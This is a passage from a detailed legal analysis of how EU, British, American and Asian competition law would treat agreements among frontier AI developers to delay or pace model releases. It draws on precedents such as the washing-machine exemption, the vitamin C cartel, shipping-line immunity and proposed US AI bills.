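4. They exchange only the sensitive information they need to set and apply the standard.
5. Companies outside the group can use the standard on the same terms.
6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or the members hold no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

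The Guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so developers could argue that preventing AI cyberattacks qualifies. The leading developers would together hold more than 20 percent of the market, so they would have to show that their standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. An agreement to fix one dangerous ability before release might meet that test, but a six-month cap on training would probably fail it because of the effect on quality.

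Outside this safe harbour, a restrictive agreement must satisfy Article 101(3). The most encouraging precedent is an agreement among nearly all the manufacturers selling washing machines in Europe to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The Commission exempted it in 2000 under the old notification system. It accepted that customers would have less choice, but the remaining machines used less electricity, so buyers would recover the extra cost through lower bills. The manufacturers still competed on price and other features. An agreement to withhold AI models that fail a safety test has a similar structure, but it would not reliably lower subscribers' bills. Its benefit is a smaller chance of harm, and much of that harm would fall on other people.

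The Guidelines count such wider benefits only if the customers who lose out also receive enough of them to make up for their loss. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority used a similar approach to assess a plan by supermarkets to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It found that customers were willing to pay about 82 cents more per kilo for improvements that would cost €1.46 per kilo, and concluded that the plan could not be exempted. Nobody has measured what subscribers would pay for a safer but slower AI industry.

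### Guidance letters and other assurances

A company that remains unsure can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. Under rules revised in 2022, the question must be new and important enough to justify the effort, and it must concern a real plan. The Commission won't normally fine a company that relies on a letter in good faith, but the letter doesn't bind national authorities or courts.

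The Commission rarely issues such letters. In July 2025 it advised port operators that wanted to jointly buy electric equipment for moving containers, and carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. It can act faster in an emergency. In April 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines that wanted to coordinate production for hospitals running short of drugs. The makers had to record their discussions, let other producers join and not discuss prices. Developers could accept those terms, but a pacing agreement would restrict output, whereas the medicine makers wanted to increase it.

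The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Such a declaration would bind national authorities and so give developers much more certainty than a letter. The Commission has had this power since 2004 but had never used it as of its 2024 review of Regulation 1/2003.

The AI Act offers a separate route. A developer whose model poses a serious risk can promise the AI Office to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make the promise binding. If the Office negotiated with each developer separately and set each deadline itself, the developers would not need an agreement among themselves. But if they first agreed to offer the same six-month delay, the Commission's later approval would not undo that agreement.

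### Britain: the CMA and the AI Security Institute

In Britain, the CMA enforces the Chapter I prohibition, a domestic version of Article 101. It can fine companies, ask a court to disqualify a director for up to 15 years, and bring criminal charges against people who take part in a cartel. The crime covers agreements to limit production or supply as well as price fixing, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. People do not commit the crime if they publish the details of the agreement in an official gazette before carrying it out. Two executives who published their agreement to pause in this way could therefore avoid prison, although their companies could still be fined.

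In February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into suspected information sharing among major hotel chains through a common data provider, according to Mayer Brown. It could similarly investigate a cloud company that carried secrets between AI developers.

The AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, so developers can skip its tests. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Developers who see rivals skip the tests without consequences may want to agree that all of them will submit their models. Such an agreement would probably be lawful, as long as each developer decided for itself when to release. A statute requiring testing would make the agreement unnecessary. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law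 that would also put the Institute on a statutory footing.

The CMA discusses AI with the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the Institute is not a member. The CMA could still consult the Institute about a particular model. The Institute has reason to be careful about helping, because developers might stop giving it access if they expected its staff to pass information to cartel investigators.

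British ministers can exempt agreements from the Chapter I prohibition by order, without a new Act, if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets coordinate limits on purchases per customer during the pandemic, but the order didn't let the supermarkets share information on costs or prices. A similar order could permit safety talks among developers, or even an agreed short delay, while excluding discussion of fees. Ministers would still have to explain why the reason was exceptional and compelling, and the order would exempt developers only under British law.

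### The CMA's guidance on environmental agreements

In October 2023 the CMA published its Green Agreements Guidance, which contains two unusual provisions that some supporters of AI safety cooperation might want to copy. Companies can discuss a planned agreement with the CMA, which promises not to fine them later if it raised no concerns or they dealt with the ones it raised. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA also counts the benefit to everyone in Britain, while the ordinary rule counts only the benefit to the affected customers.

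A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose an agreed delay costs 5 million British subscribers £10 each, or £50 million, and prevents cyberattacks that would cost the country's 68 million people £200 million. If the benefit is spread evenly, subscribers receive about £15 million of it. The agreement fails the ordinary test because this is less than the £50 million they lose. Under the climate rule, the CMA would compare the same loss with the full £200 million, and the agreement could pass.

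The guidance doesn't currently apply to AI safety because it covers environmental agreements and excludes wider social aims such as better working conditions. The CMA could write a new version for AI, but part of its reasoning for climate change would be hard to transfer. Britain has legally binding targets for greenhouse gases, and the government publishes values for a tonne of carbon, so companies have some way to show what an agreement is worth. But there is no official target for the pace of AI development and no accepted figure for the chance of a disaster.

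The CMA also can't protect companies from private claims. Its first published advice under the guidance, in late 2023, concerned a Fairtrade Foundation proposal for supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade products. A wrong decision in that case might make groceries slightly more expensive, whereas wrongly approving a pause by all the leading AI developers could hold back an entire industry. A version of the guidance for AI should therefore probably start with tests and warnings and leave out pauses.

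### Official reactions to the pacing proposal

The Commission reacted cautiously at first. On 14 September its technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said companies were responsible for proving that their services were safe. According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, he knew of no contact from Anthropic about pacing and said the Commission would not hold such bilateral talks anyway. He added that the Commission had already sent its first requests for information under the AI Act. By 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing the incidents at AI laboratories as the Act's first test.

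Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more welcoming. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that the steps she announced to address the danger were partnerships and a meeting. She didn't announce an exemption. Her plan doesn't strictly contradict Regnier's statement, since he ruled out bilateral talks and she proposed to invite several companies. But a joint meeting carries more legal risk, because the developers would discuss their plans in front of one another.

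Her support would not make a resulting agreement lawful. Under EU case law, companies' conduct falls outside Article 101 only if the law requires it or leaves them no room to compete. Article 101 still applied to the Irish beef processors' plan, even though the plan had followed the recommendations of a task force set up by the agriculture minister.

The day after von der Leyen's speech, the EU's antitrust chief took a different position, judging by the title of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Ribera had made a related argument in June, when MLex (2026) quoted her as saying that competition enforcement helps "to ensure that innovation remains open to all". More competitors can reduce the danger of depending on a single company, but they can also make each developer more afraid to slow down. The Commission will have to weigh these effects if it ever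 reviews a pacing agreement. As of early December, it does not appear to have published guidance on such agreements.

Huijts offers the most useful private analysis so far. He thinks Article 101 may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they don't make it harder for other companies to enter the market or grow. That is a sensible test for the talks von der Leyen proposed, but it would not be enough for a joint delay, which can harm customers even if no smaller company is shut out.

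The Commission's known AI cases mostly concern the power of individual companies. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. When Meta proposed to charge for access, Ribera said this "does not change our preliminary view" that the company was abusing a dominant position (European Interest, *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*). *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) adds that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other chipmakers after buying it. These cases could preserve alternatives for customers, but they don't clarify which safety agreements developers may make with each other.

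It is unclear whether any national competition authority in the EU has taken a position on pacing, and the CMA does not appear to have taken one. The CMA came closest to judging cooperation between developers in March 2025, when it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not gained control. In November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded to the British launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, with a statement on consumer protection.

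British ministers have said more, but not about competition law. LBC's *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats* reports that in September Rayner, the Housing Secretary, said she was pleased that the companies were talking about threats as well as opportunities. *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by October the government was preparing new safety measures and warning that Britain could not rely on technology companies to police themselves.

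## Agreements that fall under several countries' laws

An exemption from Congress or British ministers has no force abroad, but if four developers agree to hold back their models, customers in Germany, Britain and Japan all have to wait. Each country's competition authority then has to decide whether its law applies to an agreement made in California, and whether another government's approval should affect its decision.

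### How a country claims an agreement made abroad

American courts have used an effects test since 1945, when Judge Learned Hand applied the Sherman Act to foreign aluminium producers who had agreed abroad to limit their output. Congress restated the test in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The 1982 Act exempts conduct involving foreign commerce other than imports from the Sherman Act, unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports or on an American exporter, and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim.

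The last requirement decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama, who had bought their vitamins outside the United States, sued in Washington for triple damages. The Court assumed that their losses were independent of the higher prices Americans paid, and held that such losses give no claim under the Sherman Act. Germany, Canada and Japan had objected that the suit would let plaintiffs bypass those countries' less generous rules on damages and make cartel members more reluctant to confess.

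This rule would apply to a German subscriber who wanted to join *Buist v. Anthropic*. She could argue that her loss is not independent, because the developers held back the same model everywhere. But after *Empagran* was sent back to the appeals court, that court required the effect in the United States to directly cause the foreign loss. A joint delay harms German and American subscribers at the same time, and neither loss causes the other, so she would probably have to sue in Germany.

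The 1982 Act also leaves American companies free to make anticompetitive agreements that harm only foreign markets. If four developers agreed to delay a model's release in Europe alone, American law would probably not stop them.

The EU has two tests for whether its law applies to an agreement. Under the implementation test, which the Court of Justice adopted in a 1988 case about wood pulp, EU law applies if companies carry out their agreement in Europe, wherever they made it. Under the qualified effects test, it applies if the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there. A lower EU court accepted this second test in 1999, but Competition Bulletin (2017) notes that the Court of Justice first recognised it in 2017.

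The European Commission fined Intel, an American chipmaker, €1.06 billion, partly for paying computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products that used a rival's chips. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over its deals with Lenovo, a Chinese company, because they concerned chips for delivery in China. In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that probable effects in Europe were enough for jurisdiction, and that Intel could not avoid it by splitting one strategy into small deals that each had little effect there.

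One passage of the judgment comes close to a pacing agreement. The worldwide launch of certain computers had slipped, and there was evidence of planned sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That was enough to show at least potential effects in Europe. *Intel* concerned the abuse of a dominant position, but the same tests apply to agreements under Article 101. (The Court sent the case back on other grounds. The Commission later imposed a smaller fine for the payments alone, which an EU court cut to about €237 million in December 2025.)

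### A six-month delay under an American exemption

Suppose Congress exempts safety agreements from antitrust law, and four American developers then agree to delay their next models by six months. If the exemption also covered state law, the developers would face little antitrust risk in the United States.

The European Commission could still act. The American exporters in the wood pulp case had relied on the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which exempts export cartels from American antitrust law. The Court of Justice held that the Act permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both American and European law. The same reasoning would apply to an exemption for pacing. Even a short agreement could lead to a large fine. Under the Commission's guidelines, the starting amount for a developer with yearly sales of €4 billion in Europe could be as high as €1.6 billion,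 which includes a charge of up to 25 percent of a year's sales for joining an output cartel, however long it lasts. The Commission could order the developers to end the agreement, but it could not force a developer to release a model that the developer still wanted to hold back.

In Britain, the Chapter I prohibition used to cover only agreements that companies implemented there. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements implemented elsewhere that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the country. The CMA could therefore investigate such an agreement unless ministers exempted it by order. British subscribers could also bring a collective claim on behalf of every affected customer who did not opt out, though they would recover only their actual loss.

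In 2017, Japan's Supreme Court read the country's competition law broadly enough to cover a foreign cartel in television tubes. The sellers had agreed on prices in Southeast Asia and delivered the tubes to factories there, but the factories belonged to Japanese companies that had negotiated the purchases from Japan. An AI model that Japanese customers use directly would have a much simpler link to Japan. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) could order the developers to abandon the delay, and could charge each of them 10 percent of its sales of the affected product in Japan while the agreement lasted.

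China would have the weakest legal case. Its Anti-Monopoly Law covers foreign agreements that restrict competition in the Chinese market, but a six-month delay would take little away from Chinese customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. The delay would also give Chinese developers time to catch up.

The four developers could try to avoid other countries' competition laws by delaying only their American releases. Competition authorities elsewhere would then have little to object to, but people abroad could still buy a model dangerous enough to delay in the United States.

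### The vitamin C cartel

The American exemption in this example permits the delay but does not require it. In the vitamin C litigation (2005–2022), by contrast, a government told an American court that it had required its companies to collude.

China began organising its vitamin C exporters after a price war in the 1990s. Under rules issued in 1997, exporters needed a licence, the government set production quotas, and a committee of manufacturers coordinated export prices. By 2001 Chinese companies had about 60 percent of the world market. China joined the World Trade Organization that December and told the other members that it had given up control of vitamin C exports from January 2002. But under a new system, each export contract needed a seal from an official chamber of commerce, which checked that the price matched what the industry had agreed.

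American buyers sued four Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting supply. The defendants hardly disputed the conduct but said that Chinese law had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting them, the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The trial judge was unconvinced and let the case go to a jury. Three defendants settled for a total of $33.5 million. In March 2013 the jury found Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent company liable for $54.1 million, and the judgment came to $147.8 million after tripling and adjustments.

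An appeals court threw out the award in 2016, reasoning that it had to accept any reasonable account a foreign government gave of its own law. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co.* (2018). It held that a judge should give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. The judge can consider how clear and well supported the statement is, why the government made it, and whether the government has said something different before, as China had in its assurance to the World Trade Organization.

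In *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit examined the Chinese rules for itself and dismissed the case again, by two votes to one. It relied on comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws and official acts. The majority found a "true conflict", meaning that the exporters could not obey both countries' laws. It also considered that the companies were Chinese and had colluded in China, and that the judgment against them would irritate the Chinese government. The foreseeable harm to American buyers counted against dismissal. The majority gave particular weight to reciprocity, because the U.S. government would expect a Chinese court to accept the same defence from American exporters acting under American orders.

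Judge Wesley dissented, reading the rules as requiring, at most, a minimum price of $3.35 a kilogram. The exporters had colluded on prices well above that, so they could have obeyed both laws by each setting its own price above the minimum. The majority answered that the Ministry had required the exporters to coordinate, whatever price they agreed on. Some of the evidence fits Wesley's reading better. When the exporters failed to agree at a meeting in November 2002, each simply quoted its own price. In June 2003 they agreed on a floor of $9.20, and within weeks every manufacturer was quoting less, which looks much like the cheating economists expect in a voluntary cartel.

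The buyers appealed again, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 3 October 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. *Divined Comity*, a law journal note, argues that the dismissal was wrong in several respects.

### A pacing agreement that one government backs

If Beijing ordered Chinese developers to agree on a common delay and American customers sued them in New York, the 2021 ruling would give the developers a good defence. But the ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where *Buist* is pending. The appeals court also noted that the Justice Department had brought no criminal case and that the State Department had taken no position. Both departments might get involved in a case about frontier AI.

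An American pact would be harder to defend abroad on these grounds, because the official backing discussed in Washington so far would only permit or encourage it. Congressman Latta's draft would let developers coordinate a delay, and the White House accord is voluntary. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered an alleged conspiracy by London reinsurers that the British government called consistent with its law and policy. The Court found no conflict between British and American law, because Britain had not required the conduct. American officials would find it hard to object if the Commission treated an American exemption the same way.

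Congress could avoid the problem by ordering each developer to wait, say, 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, which would leave the developers with nothing to agree on. The vitamin C exporters got into legal trouble because their government told them to work out prices among themselves. An American statute that told developers to settle on a common waiting period would repeat that mistake, and European lawyers might argue for years about how much of the resulting agreement the statute had required.

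### China, Japan, South Korea and India

The main Asian authorities can all reach agreements made abroad that affect their own markets, but they differ in what they can permit.

| Authority | How an agreement can become lawful | Main recent work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| China: State Administration for Market Regulation | Companies prove that it serves a listed purpose, such as research, common standards or the public interest, does not seriously restrict competition and benefits consumers. | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |
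| Japan: Japan Fair Trade Commission | The prohibition covers only restraints "contrary to the public interest", an exception that courts read narrowly. Companies can consult the JFTC in advance. | Report on generative AI, June 2025 |
| South Korea: Korea Fair Trade Commission | The authority can approve it in advance for certain purposes, including research and development. | Report on generative AI, December 2024 |
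| India: Competition Commission of India | The government can exempt a practice in the public interest, or an agreement that arises from a treaty. | Market study on AI, October 2025 |

China's statute explicitly forbids competitors to restrict the development of new technology or products, and India's explicitly covers agreements between competitors that limit technical development. But China's also has an exemption for protecting the country's interests in foreign trade, and companies that use it don't have to show any benefit to consumers. Chinese developers could therefore face a strict rule when they slow down at home but a lenient one when the government sees a national advantage in the slowdown.

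The Nvidia case is a reason for caution about Chinese enforcement. The authority opened the case in December 2024, during a dispute over American limits on chip exports. Nine months later it provisionally concluded that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an old merger approval. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal. The finding may have been correct, but a developer could reasonably fear that a Chinese case against it would depend more on trade talks than on the evidence.

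Informal government guidance carries more legal weight in Japan than in the United States. In 1984, Japan's Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in an oil cartel case, but said that companies may lawfully fix a price if they are following a ministry's proper guidance. Only guidance from the Japanese government counts, so a developer could not rely on a request from Washington.

South Korea's advance approval would give a joint testing laboratory the most certainty, though an agreed delay would not easily fit any of the listed purposes. India's treaty exemption is the most useful of these provisions for pacing, but governments would first have to conclude a treaty.

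All four authorities did the work listed in the table before September 2026. The Japanese and Korean reports are mostly about companies that might use their control of chips, data or popular products against rivals. The Indian study covers pricing algorithms that might collude more than those reports do, and recommends that companies audit their own systems. Developers would find little in any of this work to indicate how the authorities would treat a pacing agreement.

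### How authorities work together

Cooperation between competition authorities can be very effective against an ordinary cartel. In May 2007, American agents arrested eight executives in Houston over a cartel in marine hose, which carries oil between tankers and storage. European and British officials searched company offices at about the same time. Three British executives pleaded guilty in the United States and then in Britain. If developers secretly fixed token prices, the authorities could cooperate in much the same way.

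Formal agreements between competition authorities mostly provide for notice and consultation. Under a 1991 agreement, the American agencies and the European Commission tell each other about cases that affect the other's interests, and either side can ask the other to act against conduct in the other's territory. Neither can hand over protected documents without the company's consent. A company that has confessed usually consents, but the members of a public pacing agreement would have no reason to. A European request to act would also achieve nothing if Congress had exempted the pacing agreement, because the American agencies would have no violation to pursue.

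American authorities have had a memorandum with their Chinese counterparts since 2011, but it provides for little more than dialogue. In the International Competition Network, founded in 2001, more than 130 authorities compare methods and write recommendations. The network can't decide cases, and China's authority was not a member as of 2025. The network could still draft common advice on safety cooperation, so that a testing scheme designed for one country would not break the law in another.

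The heads of the Commission's competition department, the CMA, the FTC and the Antitrust Division issued the best-known joint statement on AI in July 2024. They warned about control of chips and data, and about partnerships between large companies and developers, and stressed that each authority would make its own decisions. By the end of January 2025, three of the four signatories had left office. Without a new statement, developers can't assume that the four authorities still agree, and the 2024 statement contains no guidance on what to do about a delay.

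### A pact with or without Chinese developers

Amodei's preferred regulation would cover all American frontier companies but not their Chinese rivals. If Chinese models were nine months behind (an invented figure), one joint delay of six months would cut the American lead to three months, and a second would put American companies three months behind. American developers would know this when they signed, so the agreement might not survive its first extension. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and customers who didn't want to wait could run one on rented computers. According to The American Conservative, such open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

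A pact that leaves out Chinese developers is less useful for safety but easier to defend in court. If customers can switch to a Chinese model, the delay harms them less, and the pact's members can more easily show that they meet the European condition that an agreement must not eliminate competition. A pact that stops dangerous development more completely is harder to justify under competition law. The members would also be tempted to ask governments to restrict Chinese models on safety grounds. That restriction might be justified, but it would remove the alternative that made their agreement easier to defend.

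Chinese developers have little reason to join voluntarily. On 18 September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) said the American appeal had an "ulterior motive" of maintaining market dominance, and pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to go public. The newspaper is state-run. Its view isn't necessarily government policy, but a Chinese executive who wanted to sign would have to explain why the newspaper was wrong.

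A private pact that included Chinese developers would break competition law in more places. It could also breach export controls, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* includes among the legal risks of pacing. American engineers might need a licence to explain to a Chinese rival how they test a model for dangerous abilities. Neither side could check the other's data centres without help from its government.

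Governments have arranged limits on output before. In 1981, under American pressure, Japan restricted its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Japanese carmakers worried about antitrust suits, so the U.S. Attorney General wrote that American courts would probably treat their compliance as compelled if the Japanese government ordered it. The arrangement stayed in place, and American buyers paid more for Japanese cars. To pace AI development, Washington and Beijing could each pass a law imposing the same waiting period on their own developers, so the companies would have no agreement to defend.

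Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined, so a producer gained less by moving abroad. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because a model can be downloaded across a border. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers on the same chips, inside data centres that the governments involved treat as national assets.

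## A sector regulator with competition powers

An authority needs technical staff to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers, and an AI regulator is more likely to employ them than a competition authority is. Congress could create such a regulator and give it some power over agreements between developers. Other industries have tried three versions of this idea. American shipping companies file their agreements with a regulator and gain antitrust immunity. Several British regulators enforce competition law alongside the CMA. In American securities and telecoms, courts have had to decide how far regulation displaces antitrust law.

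### Agreements on file in ocean shipping

The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) is an independent American agency that supervises international shipping lines. The Shipping Act of 1984 lets competing lines agree on prices, sailings or shared ships:

1. The lines file the agreement with the FMC.
2. The FMC publishes a notice, and anyone may comment.
3. The agreement takes effect after 45 days, unless the FMC finds a formal defect or asks for more information, which restarts the clock.
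4. From then on the agreement is immune from antitrust law, while the FMC monitors it through minutes and regular data.
5. If the FMC concludes that the agreement is likely, by reducing competition, to raise costs or cut service unreasonably, it can ask a federal court for an injunction. It has to prove its case.

The FMC appears never to have won such an injunction. It tried in 2008, after the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach jointly decided to replace old diesel trucks. The FMC challenged commercial conditions, such as Los Angeles's demand that trucking companies employ their drivers directly, but not the ban on old trucks. A judge refused a preliminary injunction in April 2009. The FMC was still right to treat the ban and the commercial conditions separately. A regulator reviewing a safety agreement between AI developers would also have to separate the part that reduces danger from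 the parts that only restrict business.

The lack of injunctions doesn't prove that the FMC is passive, because lines may amend an agreement once it starts asking questions. The evidence on prices is also mixed. In 2022 the White House complained that three alliances controlled 80 percent of the world's container capacity, up from about 30 percent for the leading three between 1996 and 2011. The price of shipping a container from Asia to the American west coast had risen from under $2,000 before the pandemic to between $12,000 and $20,000 in September 2021, depending on the index. But the FMC investigated and blamed demand and congestion, and by early 2023 prices had fallen back below $2,000 with the same alliances in place, which fits a shortage better than a cartel. The EU has nonetheless ended such immunity, removing its exemption for price agreements between shipping lines in 2008 and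 its exemption for ship-sharing in 2024.

The American immunity covers only agreements that the lines have filed, but the Act also limits private lawsuits over secret ones. Several car-shipping companies fixed prices without filing anything, and the Justice Department obtained more than $255 million in criminal fines from five of them. When customers sued, an appeals court held in 2017 that the Shipping Act barred their antitrust claims and that they had to seek compensation from the FMC. If Congress copied the Act for AI without changing this rule, subscribers could lose their right to triple damages even when developers fixed prices in secret.

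### British regulators that share competition powers

In Britain, the regulators for communications (Ofcom), energy, water, railways, aviation and finance can apply the same competition law as the CMA. Since 2014 they have divided cases as follows:

1. A regulator or the CMA tells the other before it acts on a suspected breach in the regulated industry.
2. They agree which of them is better placed to investigate. If they can't agree, the CMA decides.
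3. Whoever takes the case can demand documents and impose fines, as the CMA can.
4. The CMA can take a case over from a regulator if it thinks this would better promote competition.

Parliament adopted these rules because the regulators had hardly used their powers. When the government reviewed the system in 2011, they had found only two infringements in about a decade, and both concerned a single dominant company. They have since brought some cartel cases:

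| Regulator and year | Conduct | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority, 2017 | An airport and a parking company fixed parking prices | £12,500 |
| Financial Conduct Authority, 2019 | Fund managers shared their bidding plans before share sales | About £415,000 |
| Ofgem (energy), 2019 | Two suppliers agreed not to take each other's customers, with help from a software company | £870,000 |
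| Ofcom, 2019 | Royal Mail and a parcel reseller divided customers | £40,000 |
| Payment Systems Regulator, 2022 | Companies selling prepaid cards to public bodies divided the market | More than £33 million |

Together these fines come to about £34 million. The CMA fined four banks more than £104 million in 2025 because their traders had shared sensitive information about government bonds, even though the FCA could have taken a case like that. Ofcom's largest competition fine, £50 million in 2018, was against a single company, Royal Mail, for abusing its dominance.

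Fines are an imperfect measure of a regulator's effectiveness, since a regulator that can rewrite a licence may stop bad conduct without fining anyone. Holding both competition and regulatory powers can also help. In the fund managers' case, the FCA fined the companies under competition law and one manager personally under its ordinary rules. Still, there is little sign that industry knowledge alone makes a regulator good at finding cartels.

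### When regulation displaces antitrust

An American regulator can weaken antitrust law even if Congress never mentions immunity. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of conspiring over the sale of new technology shares. The banks had allegedly made buyers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, or pay inflated commissions. The Supreme Court threw the case out because securities law was "clearly incompatible" with an antitrust suit. It considered four things:

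1. whether the securities regulator had authority over the conduct
2. whether it had used that authority
3. whether applying both laws risked conflicting standards
4. whether the conduct lay at the centre of what securities law regulates.

The regulator also disapproved of the conduct, but it allowed banks to ask investors about their plans to buy more shares. The Court feared that juries around the country would punish banks for asking legitimate questions.

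Investors received some compensation, because securities lawsuits over more than 300 share offerings settled for $586 million in 2009. The evidence on prices is less reassuring. The economists Hsuan-Chi Chen and Jay Ritter found that in the late 1990s banks charged exactly 7 percent on more than nine in ten medium-sized offerings. That doesn't prove collusion, but a competition authority would want to investigate such a pattern.

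*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) shows a more limited effect. Verizon had a legal duty to let rivals use its telephone network and handled their orders badly. Regulators made it pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that bought its service from one of the rivals then sued under antitrust law. Congress had specified that nothing in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 would "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws, so the Supreme Court accepted that Verizon had no immunity. But the law firm lost because antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its competitors, and the Court saw little reason to extend that duty when a regulator was already dealing with the problem.

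*Trinko* threatens cases about collusion less, and the Court called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust". Three years later, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The customers lost because they had alleged little more than parallel conduct, not because a regulator supervised the industry.

### Proposals for an American AI regulator

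Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and left open whether a public agency or licensed private organisations should do the testing. He proposed no power over agreements between developers. The FAA has no power over airline alliances either, because its parent, the Department of Transportation, decides whether to give them antitrust immunity.

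The most detailed bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license outside assessors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor and give it access to the company's records, systems and staff. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and after that for renewable 90-day periods. A developer that ignored an order for 90 days could owe $900 million.

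The other main proposals divide authority differently:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Power over agreements between developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported |
| Talks between Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government, subject to challenge in court | None reported |
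| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by pausing advanced development until a new agency exists | None reported |
| National AI Charter Act (an outline) | A federal approval process before release | A ban on shared boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Nobody | The Justice Department receives notice of joint delays and can sue |

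Three accounts of proposed AI legislation mention no power to approve or forbid agreements between developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the Senate talks, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the kill-switch and superintelligence bills. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no antitrust provision in the FRONTIER Act. The bill calls for a yearly report on competition, but only among the assessors.

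Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan comes closest to a sector regulator with competition powers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and dominant companies that suppressed competitors could face orders to split up. These rules would remove some of the ties that let rivals learn each other's plans, but they wouldn't settle whether two developers without such ties may delay their models together. The plan is still an outline without bill text.

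None of the proposals was close to becoming law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in late November that Congress had not yet enacted the bipartisan proposals. Lau and colleagues wrote that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Reuters considered the Senate proposal unlikely to pass because President Trump had suggested in September that existing powers were enough.

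### A filing system without a shipping regulator

The July exemption bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), looks a lot like the Shipping Act. It would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit AI. That wording makes clear that the delay itself would be lawful, a point Latta's June draft left uncertain. As in shipping, the companies would notify the government, gain immunity and keep it unless the government went to court.

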